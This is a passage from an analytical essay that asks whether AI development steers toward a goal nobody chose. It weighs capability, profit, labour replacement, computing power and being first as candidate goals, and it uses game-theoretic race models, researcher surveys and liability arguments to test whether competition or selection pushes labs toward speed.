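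That is good evidence of steady direction at one lab on one kind of text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded with Anthropic's curve, which also falls over time. But Kaplan warns that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A fair test of the capability candidate would therefore need several measures, including how much real work models complete.

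The candidate would be in doubt if all of these measures stayed flat for a year or more while labs still had money, chips and legal permission to continue, or if labs regularly gave up capability when it conflicted with something else. Such conflicts do arise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI, cites research in which making a model safer reduced its accuracy. Developers of frontier models also rarely publish results on tests of responsible AI, such as fairness tests. This suggests that they prefer to advertise other results, but it doesn't show whether they put capability first when a conflict arises in training.

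### What influential papers valued

The most detailed evidence on what AI researchers reward now mostly describes the field's past. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality presented as desirable. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values.

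Performance appeared most often, in 96 per cent of the papers. Generalisation, meaning success on new data, appeared in 89 per cent and efficiency in 84 per cent. No paper mentioned justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight per cent of the papers did not mention any social need that the work might serve, and only 4 per cent made a rigorous case for such a connection. Two of the 100 papers mentioned possible harms.

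The method involves judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed only moderately on which values a given paper contained. They agreed much more on which values were most common overall. Performance leads by so much that a few disputed sentences would hardly change the gap.

The meaning of the result is less certain. Birhane and colleagues point out that authors write conference papers to win over reviewers, so the papers show what authors think the community values. A researcher who cares mostly about medicine may still fill an introduction with accuracy figures because reviewers expect them. This would fit the claim about a goal nobody chose, since a community could reward performance more than its members privately want to. But Birhane and colleagues did not ask the authors what they wanted, so the study can't show that this happened.

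*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which cites an earlier version of the study, goes further and argues that prizing performance affects what other researchers study next, which turns the field even more toward performance. The paper calls this a negative feedback loop, apparently because the effect is harmful. In engineering terms it is positive feedback, so it would support drift but not steering. The evidence for the loop is also incomplete. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), a later study in the same line of research, left for future work whether stated values correlate with citations or funding.

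Birhane and colleagues collected their papers before 2020, when NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the wider effects of their work, so the figure on harms is probably out of date. More importantly, published papers have become a worse guide to the frontier. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable AI models in 2025, using a list that the research group Epoch AI selects by hand. Companies made 87 of them (91.6 per cent), and universities made one on their own. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. Yet companies produced only 11.5 per cent of AI papers in 2024 and six of that year's 100 most cited, down from 19 in 2022. Repeating the study on recent influential papers would mostly reveal the values of academics, who no longer build the most capable models.

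### Profit

Profit is an obvious candidate given the shift to industry, and it is the one Marx's formula would suggest. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of influential papers with corporate ties nearly doubled in ten years, to 79 per cent. They concluded that values such as performance and efficiency help large technology companies achieve their objectives, according to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few major AI research papers consider negative impacts*.

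Corporate control is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can also use a company to raise money for something else. Brockman and Sutskever described OpenAI's new legal structure this way in 2019, writing in *The OpenAI Mission* that OpenAI needed to raise more capital to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Founders who mainly wanted to get rich might have written the same thing, so the statement does not settle the matter, but it does show why a large fundraising round fits both candidate objectives.

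"Profit" is also ambiguous, since it could mean each lab's profit or the whole field's. In the earlier example of two labs, going slow together gave them 3 each, a total of 6, and going fast together gave them a total of 4. If AI development resembles that example, each lab pursues its own gain and the field ends up with the lowest total available. A field that aimed at total profit would behave more like a cartel. Each lab's profit is something its owners openly pursue, so it fits the shared-aim reading better than the idea of a goal nobody chose. It is mainly useful here as the rival explanation that any other candidate has to improve on.

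Present losses are not evidence against profit as the objective, because a firm may lose money for years in the hope of earning more later. But the expected date of profit can always be postponed, so a fair version of the claim would give a date by which the spending should pay off. If that date passed and labs kept building better models even though investors knew they would bring in no additional revenue, profit would be a poor explanation.

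### Replacing human labour

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Keep the Future Human, an essay that opposes building AGI, uses this definition to support its claim that the real attraction of AGI is replacing workers. It argues that AI tools can make workers more productive without being AGI, so AGI adds the ability to take over a whole job. The essay also sees much more potential revenue in replacement, claiming that companies will pay thousands of dollars a year to replace an employee but not for a productivity tool. Wages make up a large part of a world economy of about $100 trillion, so even a fraction of them would be worth trillions a year.

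The commercial argument seems plausible, but the definition is weak support for it. A definition of AGI is a way to recognise it, and paid work is a convenient measure. OpenAI also hasn't used this wording everywhere. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", with no reference to work. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, gives no definition and writes about helping people pursue their own goals. Anyone who infers a hidden purpose from the labour-based definition has to explain why the later wordings don't show that the purpose has changed. It is safer to infer the purpose from what labs build and sell.

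Economists have better evidence about the direction of innovation, though most of it predates today's AI. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. Automation displaces labour by moving tasks to machines, and new tasks for people can reinstate it. "Automation and New Tasks" (2019) estimates both effects for the United States. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48 per cent a year and reinstatement raised it by about 0.47 per cent. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to about 0.70 per cent a year and reinstatement fell to about 0.35 per cent.

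In "The Wrong Kind of AI?", Acemoglu and Restrepo suggested several reasons why innovation might lean too far toward automation. American tax law favours it, because employers pay much more tax on wages than on equipment and software. The largest technology companies also have business models based on replacing people with algorithms. Both causes already exist, and changing the tax law could help show whether companies automate only for profit. If a government taxed labour and machines equally and companies then turned to tools that assist workers, automation would have been a means to profit. If they kept automating at a loss, replacing labour would look more like a goal in itself.

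Acemoglu and Simon Johnson offer a different explanation in *Power and Progress* (2023), arguing that the direction of technology reflects the vision of the people with the most influence over it. In their view, AI researchers and executives have admired machines that match human abilities when they could have aimed for machines that are useful to people. If they are right, influential people did choose the direction of AI development.

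### More computing power

Few writers say outright that AI development aims at computing power itself, but charts of chips and data centres often stand in for its goal. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and has reached the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Altman admits that buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue looks weird, and explains it by a belief that cheap and plentiful AI will make everyone better off.

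Kaplan's figures are the best evidence that more computing power isn't itself the goal. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than that. Outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, meaning methods that get more out of the same chips.

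If labs wanted larger training runs for their own sake, they would have no interest in a method that made a smaller run good enough. Anthropic used such methods and released the results. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, which rules out one possible objection. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for exceptions and that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

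A more serious limitation of the figures is that they count operations per model. A lab can train each model with little computing and still buy every chip it can get, for experiments and for serving customers. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. So the figures are strong evidence against the idea that the objective is bigger training runs, but only weak evidence against the idea that it is more computing in total. Seeing labs cancel chip orders after an efficiency gain while their models kept improving would refute the second idea, and seeing them buy chips that improved neither their models nor their revenue would support it.

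Computing power is a good example of a means that can be mistaken for an end. Travellers from London to Edinburgh pass through York, so an observer who watched only the first half of the journey might conclude that they were going to York. Closing the station at York or offering a direct train would show whether they were. Better algorithms similarly offer AI developers a route to their goal that depends less on computing power, and Anthropic took that route.

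Capability raises the same question. OpenAI's charter says the company has to be at the cutting edge of capability to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. *The Checklist*, an Anthropic researcher's plan for AI safety, similarly says that safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. Both present capability as a means to safety. They may be sincere, but labs with quite different ultimate aims still all end up needing capability. If that is generally true, capability could be the field's objective without being anyone's ultimate aim. This makes it a more interesting candidate than computing power, for which labs can apparently find substitutes.

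### Being first to human-level AI

*Keep the Future Human* describes a race in which military and intelligence leaders ask privately how to get AGI first. It offers no record of those conversations, so this claim is hard to check. But the idea that labs and countries want to be first is common, and OpenAI expresses concern in its charter about a competitive race in the last stages before AGI.

Only one lab can be first, however, so being first can be the aim of each lab but not of the field. The nearest objective for the field would be that human-level AI arrives as early as possible, whoever builds it. People who wanted only that might combine their staff and chips in whichever project was ahead, if that saved time, while people who wanted to be first would keep their own projects going.

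In its charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously, and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If a lab kept such a promise, that would be strong evidence that being first is not its aim. The labs' continued competition is much weaker evidence that being first is the aim, because OpenAI could reasonably think that it is ahead or that no rival meets the conditions.

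Being first also has an end point, which higher capability does not. If labs reached human-level AI by a definition they had all accepted and then carried on at the same speed, reaching it first would not have been their goal. Altman and Brockman's call to continue building smarter AI suggests that at least one lab would carry on. The definition has to be fixed in advance, though, or anyone could defend this candidate objective by saying that the labs had not reached human-level AI yet.

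### What AI researchers say they want

The claim that AI development has a goal nobody chose depends on the field's direction differing from what the people in it want. If nearly all of them wanted more capable AI at the present speed, their shared aim would be enough to explain that direction.

One of the main scientific societies for AI, AAAI (2025), surveyed researchers for a panel report on the future of AI research. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* gives some of the results. Of the 475 respondents, 67 per cent were academics and 19 per cent worked for companies. Designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits was a higher priority than pursuing AGI directly for 77 per cent, and 23 per cent chose the reverse. Several of the richest labs are pursuing AGI directly, so on its face there is a gap between what most respondents prefer and what those labs are doing, as the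 claim requires.

But most of the respondents don't build frontier models. Academics working without companies produced only one of the 95 notable models of 2025. When companies don't do what academics want, the simplest explanation is that the companies are pursuing their own goals. The respectable answer was also easy to give, because hardly anyone would say they prefer an unacceptable level of risk.

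The survey covered researchers' beliefs as well as their wishes. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the labs were doing more than scaling up, and Kaplan's account gives most of the credit to better algorithms, so this result doesn't show that the field was pursuing a strategy its own experts expected to fail. The survey also dates from before the acceleration of 2026, and respondents might answer differently now.

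An older survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked more directly about speed. It questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. About 35 per cent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future, about 38 per cent said faster progress would, and the rest chose the current speed. These results don't show the field going against a majority of researchers who wanted to slow down, because there was no such majority.

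*Pacing the Frontier* is better evidence of a gap because the lab employees who signed it do the work themselves. But the signers selected themselves, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues disagree.

Even these critics, like Amodei, Altman and Brockman, mostly object to the rate of progress. Many leaders in AI development therefore want the direction it is taking, and only its speed is plausibly something they don't want. The version of the claim most worth testing is that frontier models improve about as fast as available chips and methods allow, even when most of the people building them would prefer a slower rate.

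### Cases that separate the candidates

All five candidates predict ordinary growth, so observing it doesn't help us choose between them. The table lists what a lab would do under each candidate in five less ordinary situations. The first situation has partly happened, and what Anthropic did with its better algorithms fits every column except computing power. The others are mostly hypothetical, so we can still test the candidates by making predictions in advance.

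| Situation | Capability | Profit | Replacing labour | Computing power | Being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new method needs a tenth of the chips for the same result | Use it to build a better model | Use it wherever it earns most | Use it to automate more jobs | Ignore it | Use it to reach human level sooner |
| Customers would pay no more for a better model | Build it | Don't build it | Build it if it can take over more jobs | Build it if it needs more chips | Build it if it brings human-level AI closer |
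| Two products earn the same, but one assists staff and the other replaces them | No preference | No preference | Sell the one that replaces staff | Sell the one that needs more chips | No preference |
| A lab far behind could give its staff and chips to the leader | Agree if the best model would improve faster | Agree if the price is right | Agree if automation would speed up | Agree if total computing would grow | Refuse while it still has a chance |
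| A rival builds human-level AI | Keep improving models | Continue while it pays | Continue until machines do the jobs | Keep buying chips | Stop racing |

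## Checking whether competition pushes every lab the same way

Competition is the usual explanation for why AI might improve faster than the people building it would like. In this explanation, each lab speeds up because falling behind would hurt it more than rushing does. Whether that is true depends on how much a lab gains by being ahead and who suffers if rushing leads to an accident. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, lets us vary these factors one at a time. It can also show when competitors behave as if they shared a goal that none of them holds.

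### A race between two labs

Suppose, to use illustrative numbers, two labs compete for a prize worth 10, and each decides whether to be fast or careful. If they choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5. A fast lab beats a careful one 90 per cent of the time. But each fast lab adds a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which both labs would lose 15, so for every fast lab, each of them loses 0.2 × 15 = 3 on average.

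The table gives a lab's expected payoff for each combination of careful and fast labs. If both labs are careful, each expects 5. If only one is fast, it expects 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6, and the careful one expects 0.1 × 10 − 3 = −2. If both are fast, each expects 5 − 3 − 3 = −1.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 5 | −2 |
| Lab is fast | 6 | −1 |

Switching from careful to fast raises a lab's payoff by 1, whatever its rival does, and lowers its rival's payoff by 7, of which 4 comes from a smaller chance of the prize and 3 from extra risk. Both labs therefore go fast and get −1 each, although they would get 5 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which going fast is defecting. The simpler example of two labs had the same structure.

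Quitting would be even worse. A lab that dropped out while its rival stayed fast would have no chance of the prize but would still face the rival's 20 per cent risk of disaster, so its expected payoff would be −3. So both labs may keep racing even though they expect to lose.

When a lab switches from careful to fast, its own payoff and the number of fast labs both rise by 1, and both fall by 1 if it switches back. Two labs that look only after themselves therefore both end up fast, which makes that number as high as it can be. Someone who knew nothing about prizes or disasters could predict this by assuming that the pair wanted as many fast labs as possible. Neither lab wants that, and each would prefer its rival to be careful. The number of fast labs is an as-if objective, a quantity that a group's behaviour maximises although no member aims to. The labs do care about their payoffs, and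 their combined payoff falls as the number of fast labs rises, from 10 with none to 4 with one and −2 with two.

This as-if objective is quite fragile, because a different estimate of the damage from a disaster can change it even if the labs stay just as selfish. If a disaster lowers each lab's payoff by *D*, going fast gains a lab 4 − 0.2*D*, which is positive when *D* is below 20 and negative when it is above 20. When *D* is 25, each lab does better by being careful whatever its rival does, and the pair behaves as if it were maximising the number of careful labs.

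The labs may also disagree about the damage. If one lab puts it at 25 and the other at 15, the more worried lab stays careful and the other races. By its own estimate, the worried lab can expect 1 − 5 = −4 if it stays careful and 5 − 10 = −5 if it races too. Competition pushes every lab the same way only if they assess the risks similarly, or if the rules of the race make their assessments irrelevant.

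The pair of labs does worst on the last of the four checks for a collective goal, which is whether the proposed goal predicts behaviour better than the members' own aims do. It can't, because the number of fast labs only summarizes the labs' incentives. A reformer can still use that summary to see that replacing the managers would change nothing as long as the new ones faced the same payoffs, and that a modest change in the payoffs would lead both labs to slow down.

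### Potential games

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the general theory in "Potential Games" (1996). A potential game is one in which a single function *P* tracks every player's incentives. For any switch that one player could make alone,

change in that player's payoff = change in *P*.

Each self-interested switch therefore raises *P*. In a game with a limited number of possible choices, like the two-lab race, players who take turns improving their own positions eventually reach an equilibrium, where no single switch would raise *P* any further. They raise *P* this way even if nobody values it.

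Economists had asked the same question about ordinary markets. A monopolist maximises its profit, and a market with very many sellers behaves as if someone were maximising society's welfare. Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, derived the conditions under which a market with only a few sellers also behaves as if it were maximising a "fictitious" objective function.

The standard example is a duopoly of the kind the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described in the nineteenth century. Two firms each choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Suppose they earn 12 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂) on each unit, where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are their outputs. Firm 1's profit is *q*₁(12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂), which is highest when *q*₁ = (12 − *q*₂)/2. Likewise, firm 2's profit is highest when *q*₂ = (12 − *q*₁)/2. Both equations hold only when each firm produces 4 units, which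 gives each a profit of 4 × 4 = 16.

The function that tracks both firms' incentives is

*P* = 12(*q*₁ + *q*₂) − *q*₁² − *q*₂² − *q*₁*q*₂.

If firm 1 raises its output slightly, *P* and firm 1's profit both change at the rate 12 − 2*q*₁ − *q*₂. The same is true for firm 2. *P* is highest when each firm produces 4, for a total of 8. The firms' joint profit, however, is highest when they produce 6 in total, and the combined gain of firms and customers is highest when they produce 12.

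| Total output, split equally | Joint profit | Profit plus customers' gain | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 54 | 45 |
| 8 | 32 | 64 | 48 |
| 12 | 0 | 72 | 36 |

The market thus settles at a total of 8, which neither the firms as a group nor their customers would have picked.

This market also does better than the two labs on the checks for compensation and substitution. If a regulator limits one firm to 2 units, the other raises its output from 4 to 5, which makes up half of the loss. If one firm closes, the other raises its output to 6, which again makes up half. In the race between the two labs, a lab does not speed up when its rival slows down because it is already going fast.

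Bergstrom and Varian's *Two remarks on Cournot equilibria* (1985) shows that total output in such a market depends on the average of the firms' unit costs, not on how those costs are spread among them, as long as the same firms stay in business. If firm 1's unit cost falls by 3 and firm 2's rises by 3, firm 1 will produce 7 units and firm 2 only 1. The total is still 8, so it doesn't show that firm 2 has nearly stopped producing.

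Two profit-seeking firms and a demand curve are enough to produce a steady total like this, though it looks a lot like the result of steering. If AI labs compete in a similar way, we should expect rivals to make up part of what the field loses when one lab slows down. That alone would not show that the field has a goal beyond its members' aims.

### When there is no common objective

Some competitors have no as-if objective of this kind. Suppose two labs each choose between research methods A and B. The imitator gains 1 when both labs use the same method, because it can copy the other's work, and the innovator gains 1 when they use different methods. Both start on A. The innovator switches to B, the imitator follows, the innovator returns to A, and the imitator follows again. Each switch gains 1 for the lab that makes it, and after four switches both labs are back on A.

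The labs are back where they started after four switches, each of which gained the switcher 1. A function that tracked both labs' incentives would have to be 4 higher than at the start, which is impossible because the situation is the same. Monderer and Shapley proved that such a function exists if and only if the switchers' gains add up to zero around every loop in which two players each switch and then switch back. In the two-lab race, the gains around the loop are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so such a function exists.

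Fierce competition therefore doesn't guarantee that labs will move in a common direction. It could easily push every AI lab toward speed while they endlessly change their methods in response to one another. Anyone who claims that the field has an objective has to specify which of the labs' decisions the claim covers.

### What happens in models of the AI race

Researchers have built more detailed models of an AI race, mostly to find out when it becomes a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers a standard to avoid falling behind. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with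 probability 1 − *s*. The teams' enmity *e* runs from 0, where they don't care who succeeds, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that is 1 or more. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams disliked losing only half as much, they would choose complete safety.

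Knowing more about capability makes the teams less safe. In another case with two bitter rivals, μ is 2, so capability counts for more and cutting precautions counts for less. If neither team knows anyone's capability, both are completely safe. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent, and if each also knows the other's, it is about 42 per cent. A team that knows it is weak can try to compensate by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. When teams know only their own capability, the weakest cut precautions the most, so competition pushes all the teams in the same direction but some much harder than others.

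The model in economist Mattias Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) comes closest to the idea that competition pushes every lab the same way. In the model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions give a player a better chance of winning, but if any player loosens them past some unknown level, the technology destroys everyone. The risk therefore depends on the loosest restrictions that any player chooses.

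A player that is more careful than its rivals is no safer, because a rival has already set the risk. So it loosens its restrictions to match theirs. In every equilibrium where players don't choose at random, they are all equally reckless, even if some want to win much more than others. The player that wants to win most determines how safe that common level can be.

In Polborn's example, winning is worth only a tenth of what each player would lose in a catastrophe. If looser restrictions bring a moderate advantage, two players accept a risk of about 7 per cent in the safest equilibrium. If the advantage is very large, they accept about 42 per cent. Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because no player can reduce the risk alone.

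The players in Polborn's game converge because a careful player's restraint does not improve safety. In the two-lab game, each fast lab added its own risk, so restraint reduced the total, and the more worried lab stayed careful. Anyone who argues that a cautious lab must match its most reckless rival therefore has to show that the lab's caution would not reduce the total risk.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about the size of the disaster. It describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which firms invest and deploy as quickly as possible although they expect to lose by doing so. A catastrophe would hit the winner and the losers alike, so its harm cancels out when a firm compares racing with letting a rival win, and a bigger catastrophe deters the firm no more than a smaller one. The same thing happens in the two-lab game if a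 single fast lab is enough to create the whole 40 per cent risk. Against a fast rival, a lab can then expect 5 − 0.4*D* if it races and 1 − 0.4*D* if it doesn't, so it gains 4 by racing, however large *D* is. Against a careful rival, though, a large enough *D* still makes racing a mistake.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must divide limited staff and computing power between speed and safety. When the number of firms is below a critical level, each expects to gain from reaching AGI. Above that level, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), a public policy school, that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

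A rule that binds every AI company relieves each one of the pressure to match its rivals, so even a selfish company may want one. This could explain why the heads of AI companies call for limits while spending billions on development.

The models differ on whether more competitors increase the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they do, because dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety to speed. In Polborn's earlier model, two players are usually the worst case. With ten players in the example above, the risk falls from 42 per cent to about 21 per cent, because a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins. Armstrong and colleagues usually find more danger with more teams, but the effect can reverse when teams know only their own capability. Theory therefore gives good support to the idea that having rivals makes developers less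 careful, but not to any general rule about merging labs or breaking them up.

Limiting resources has mixed effects too. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. When there are many, it makes AGI more dangerous.

### How dangerous experts think the race is

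These models show what would follow from assumed payoffs. Expert opinion is a weak substitute for measuring the real ones, but it gives some idea of how seriously people in the field take the problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts in late 2025. It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's answers, and can then revise their own.

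The experts rated 24 risks, and "competitive dynamics" tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, they gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

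The experts also considered a scenario with practical safety measures in place. They still gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but competitive dynamics was not among them. This suggests that the experts didn't see the race as unstoppable. But the scenario assumed that people would adopt the measures, and it is hard to get competitors to do that in a race. The survey also defined competitive dynamics as a race that makes unsafe releases more likely, so the answers are about how harmful such a race would be and don't show that each lab does better by racing.

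### Races that depend on trust

Many critics of the race argument accept that labs compete but deny that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proved that identical competitors are bound to reach an outcome that is worse for all of them if two conditions hold: each does better by defecting whatever the others do, and all would do better if nobody defected. If either condition fails, other outcomes are possible. Dasdan argues that AI development has this structure only when its payoffs meet both conditions.

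RAND, an American research organisation, has a model that shows how easily the first condition can fail. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. The country that builds AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that develops normally has a probability *x* of beating one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both pay an expected cost *c*, and they pay no more if both do. Accelerating is always better if

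(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

With the two labs' numbers (*A* = 10, *B* = 0 and *x* = 0.1), the left side is 4. If *c* is 3, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 5, a country loses 1 by accelerating when its rival doesn't, but gains 4 by accelerating when its rival does, because it incurs the 5 either way. There are two equilibria, one where both countries develop normally and one where both accelerate. This is a coordination game, often called a stag hunt after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

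In a coordination game, each country would get 5 from mutual restraint and 0 from mutual acceleration. This is also a potential game, but its common function is highest where both race: it is 0 if both hold back, −1 if one accelerates and 3 if both do. A country that thought its rival equally likely to hold back or accelerate would gain (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 on average by accelerating. With these numbers, *c* would have to be above 8 before such a country held back. Between 4 and 8, restraint can last if each side trusts the other, but a country this unsure of its rival would accelerate.

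*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, applies a similar argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The alternative to racing is that nobody builds it. If *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from extinction or a similar catastrophe, holding back becomes an equilibrium once the probability of catastrophe exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). The threshold is 10 per cent if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both publicly given probabilities of 10 per cent or more, so the post concludes that an agreement should be possible by their own estimates.

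This conclusion depends on what leaders personally care about. A reader of the post pointed out that someone who expects superintelligence to save them from ageing and death may value winning very highly, which raises the threshold.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race too, which gives a self-interested country another reason not to race. This would hardly matter in a true prisoner's dilemma, where the opponent would race anyway, but it could decide the outcome in a coordination game. Whether rivals respond when one lab slows down is therefore good evidence about which game the labs are playing.

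Cooperation is also easier when the players meet repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues let AGI arrive at an unpredictable time, with smaller rewards in each round until then. When *c* = 3, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in each round without AGI, two careful countries get 1 each, two racing countries get nothing, and a country that races against a careful one gets 2. Both promise to be careful until the other races, and to race from then on. Keeping the promise is then the better choice as long as each round has more than about a 29 per cent chance of ending without AGI. Cooperation would therefore become harder to sustain as AGI came to seem imminent. It also requires each country to be able to see what the other is doing.

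*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five things that make cooperation between AI companies more likely: trust, large gains if everyone cooperates, large losses if nobody does, little to gain from cheating, and little to lose from being cheated. In the two-lab game, a lab gains only 1 by cheating a careful rival, but a careful lab that is cheated loses 7. Protecting careful labs against that loss might therefore help more than making their rivals less greedy, although a lab would still gain 1 by cheating.

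### Liability, reputation and races to the top

The race models also leave out selfish reasons labs may have to be careful. In most industries, a company that sells unsafe products loses customers, damages its reputation, and risks lawsuits and stricter regulation. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, think these incentives exist for AI companies but are probably weaker. One reason is that customers can't easily tell how safe a complex AI system is. Another is that unsafe products can harm people who never bought them, as a car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians.

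Liability could be enough to reverse the incentive to go fast in the two-lab race. Going fast gains a lab 1 and adds a 20 per cent chance of disaster, so a lab that had to pay just over 5 in compensation for each disaster it caused would expect to lose by going fast. This works only if the lab survives the disaster and can pay, and if someone can prove that the lab was responsible.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) works out how much liability would be right for a company without competitors. The company should pay for a share of any harm equal to its share of the total benefit, which is its profit plus its customers' benefit. If a product earns the company 10 and benefits its customers by 20, the company receives a third of the total benefit, so it should pay for a third of any harm. Its own interests then match those of society.

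But when two firms compete, even perfectly designed liability can fail to prevent a race. In a model by Choi and colleagues, each firm can release its AI now or test it first, and releasing early wins a larger share of the market. This advantage can lead both firms to release too soon, even when each would wait if it expected the other to wait. In that case, each releases early only because it expects the other to, which the paper calls a race driven by the "fear of missing out".

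Competition can also make firms too slow to release. If two firms' technologies are similar, each can learn whether its own product is safe from the other's release, so each may prefer to let the other take the risk. This happens when testing before release reveals little. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting for each other, and eventually to a point where holding back is also in their joint interest. Competition can therefore speed up or slow down the same two firms, depending on the level of risk.

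*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that liability can discourage even AI releases that risk human extinction, after which no court could award damages. Its reasoning is that smaller disasters and existential ones would come from the same failure to make AI do what its developers intend, and a firm can't know in advance which it will cause. The prospect of paying for a smaller disaster therefore also discourages releases that might lead to a larger one. This seems right, but it works only if firms think smaller disasters are reasonably likely.

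The advantage of being first may be smaller than the models assume. Askell and colleagues point out that later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that AI development may have no finishing line. In the two-lab game, a fast lab must beat a careful one more than 80 per cent of the time for going fast to be worthwhile. At 70 per cent, going fast lowers a lab's payoff by 1 whatever its rival does, so both labs do better by being careful.

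In a race to the top, each company raises its standards because it would otherwise lose customers, recruits or political support. Amodei argues that rivalry can improve safety practices in this way. In the two-lab game, the careful lab would then be more likely to win than the fast one, perhaps because hospitals and banks refused to buy from a company with a poor safety record. For this to happen, buyers would need reliable information about safety, and they would have to care about the risks that matter most. But a bank may insist on a model that keeps its data private without asking whether the next model could help someone build a weapon.

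Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe another way one firm can improve how others behave. If it convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors' best response is to slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. This can work even if customers don't care about safety. However, a lab that could secretly restart a large training run would have trouble convincing its competitors.

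## Checking whether selection does the steering

In the race models, labs speed up because their managers compare payoffs and decide to. But an industry can also speed up without any firm changing its behavior, if faster firms take market share from more careful ones. This kind of selection requires no strategy, so it could lead AI development to an outcome that nobody in the field intended.

The economist Armen Alchian made this argument about firms in "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory" (1950). Alchian reasoned that firms can't reliably maximise profit because they don't know the future. But firms that make a profit survive, whether through skill or luck, so an economist can predict what the survivors will be like without assuming that any of them planned it. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations.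 Soon everyone still moving is on that road, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If the petrol stations move to another road, the travellers stranded there set off again and the traffic shifts, although no traveller has changed route.

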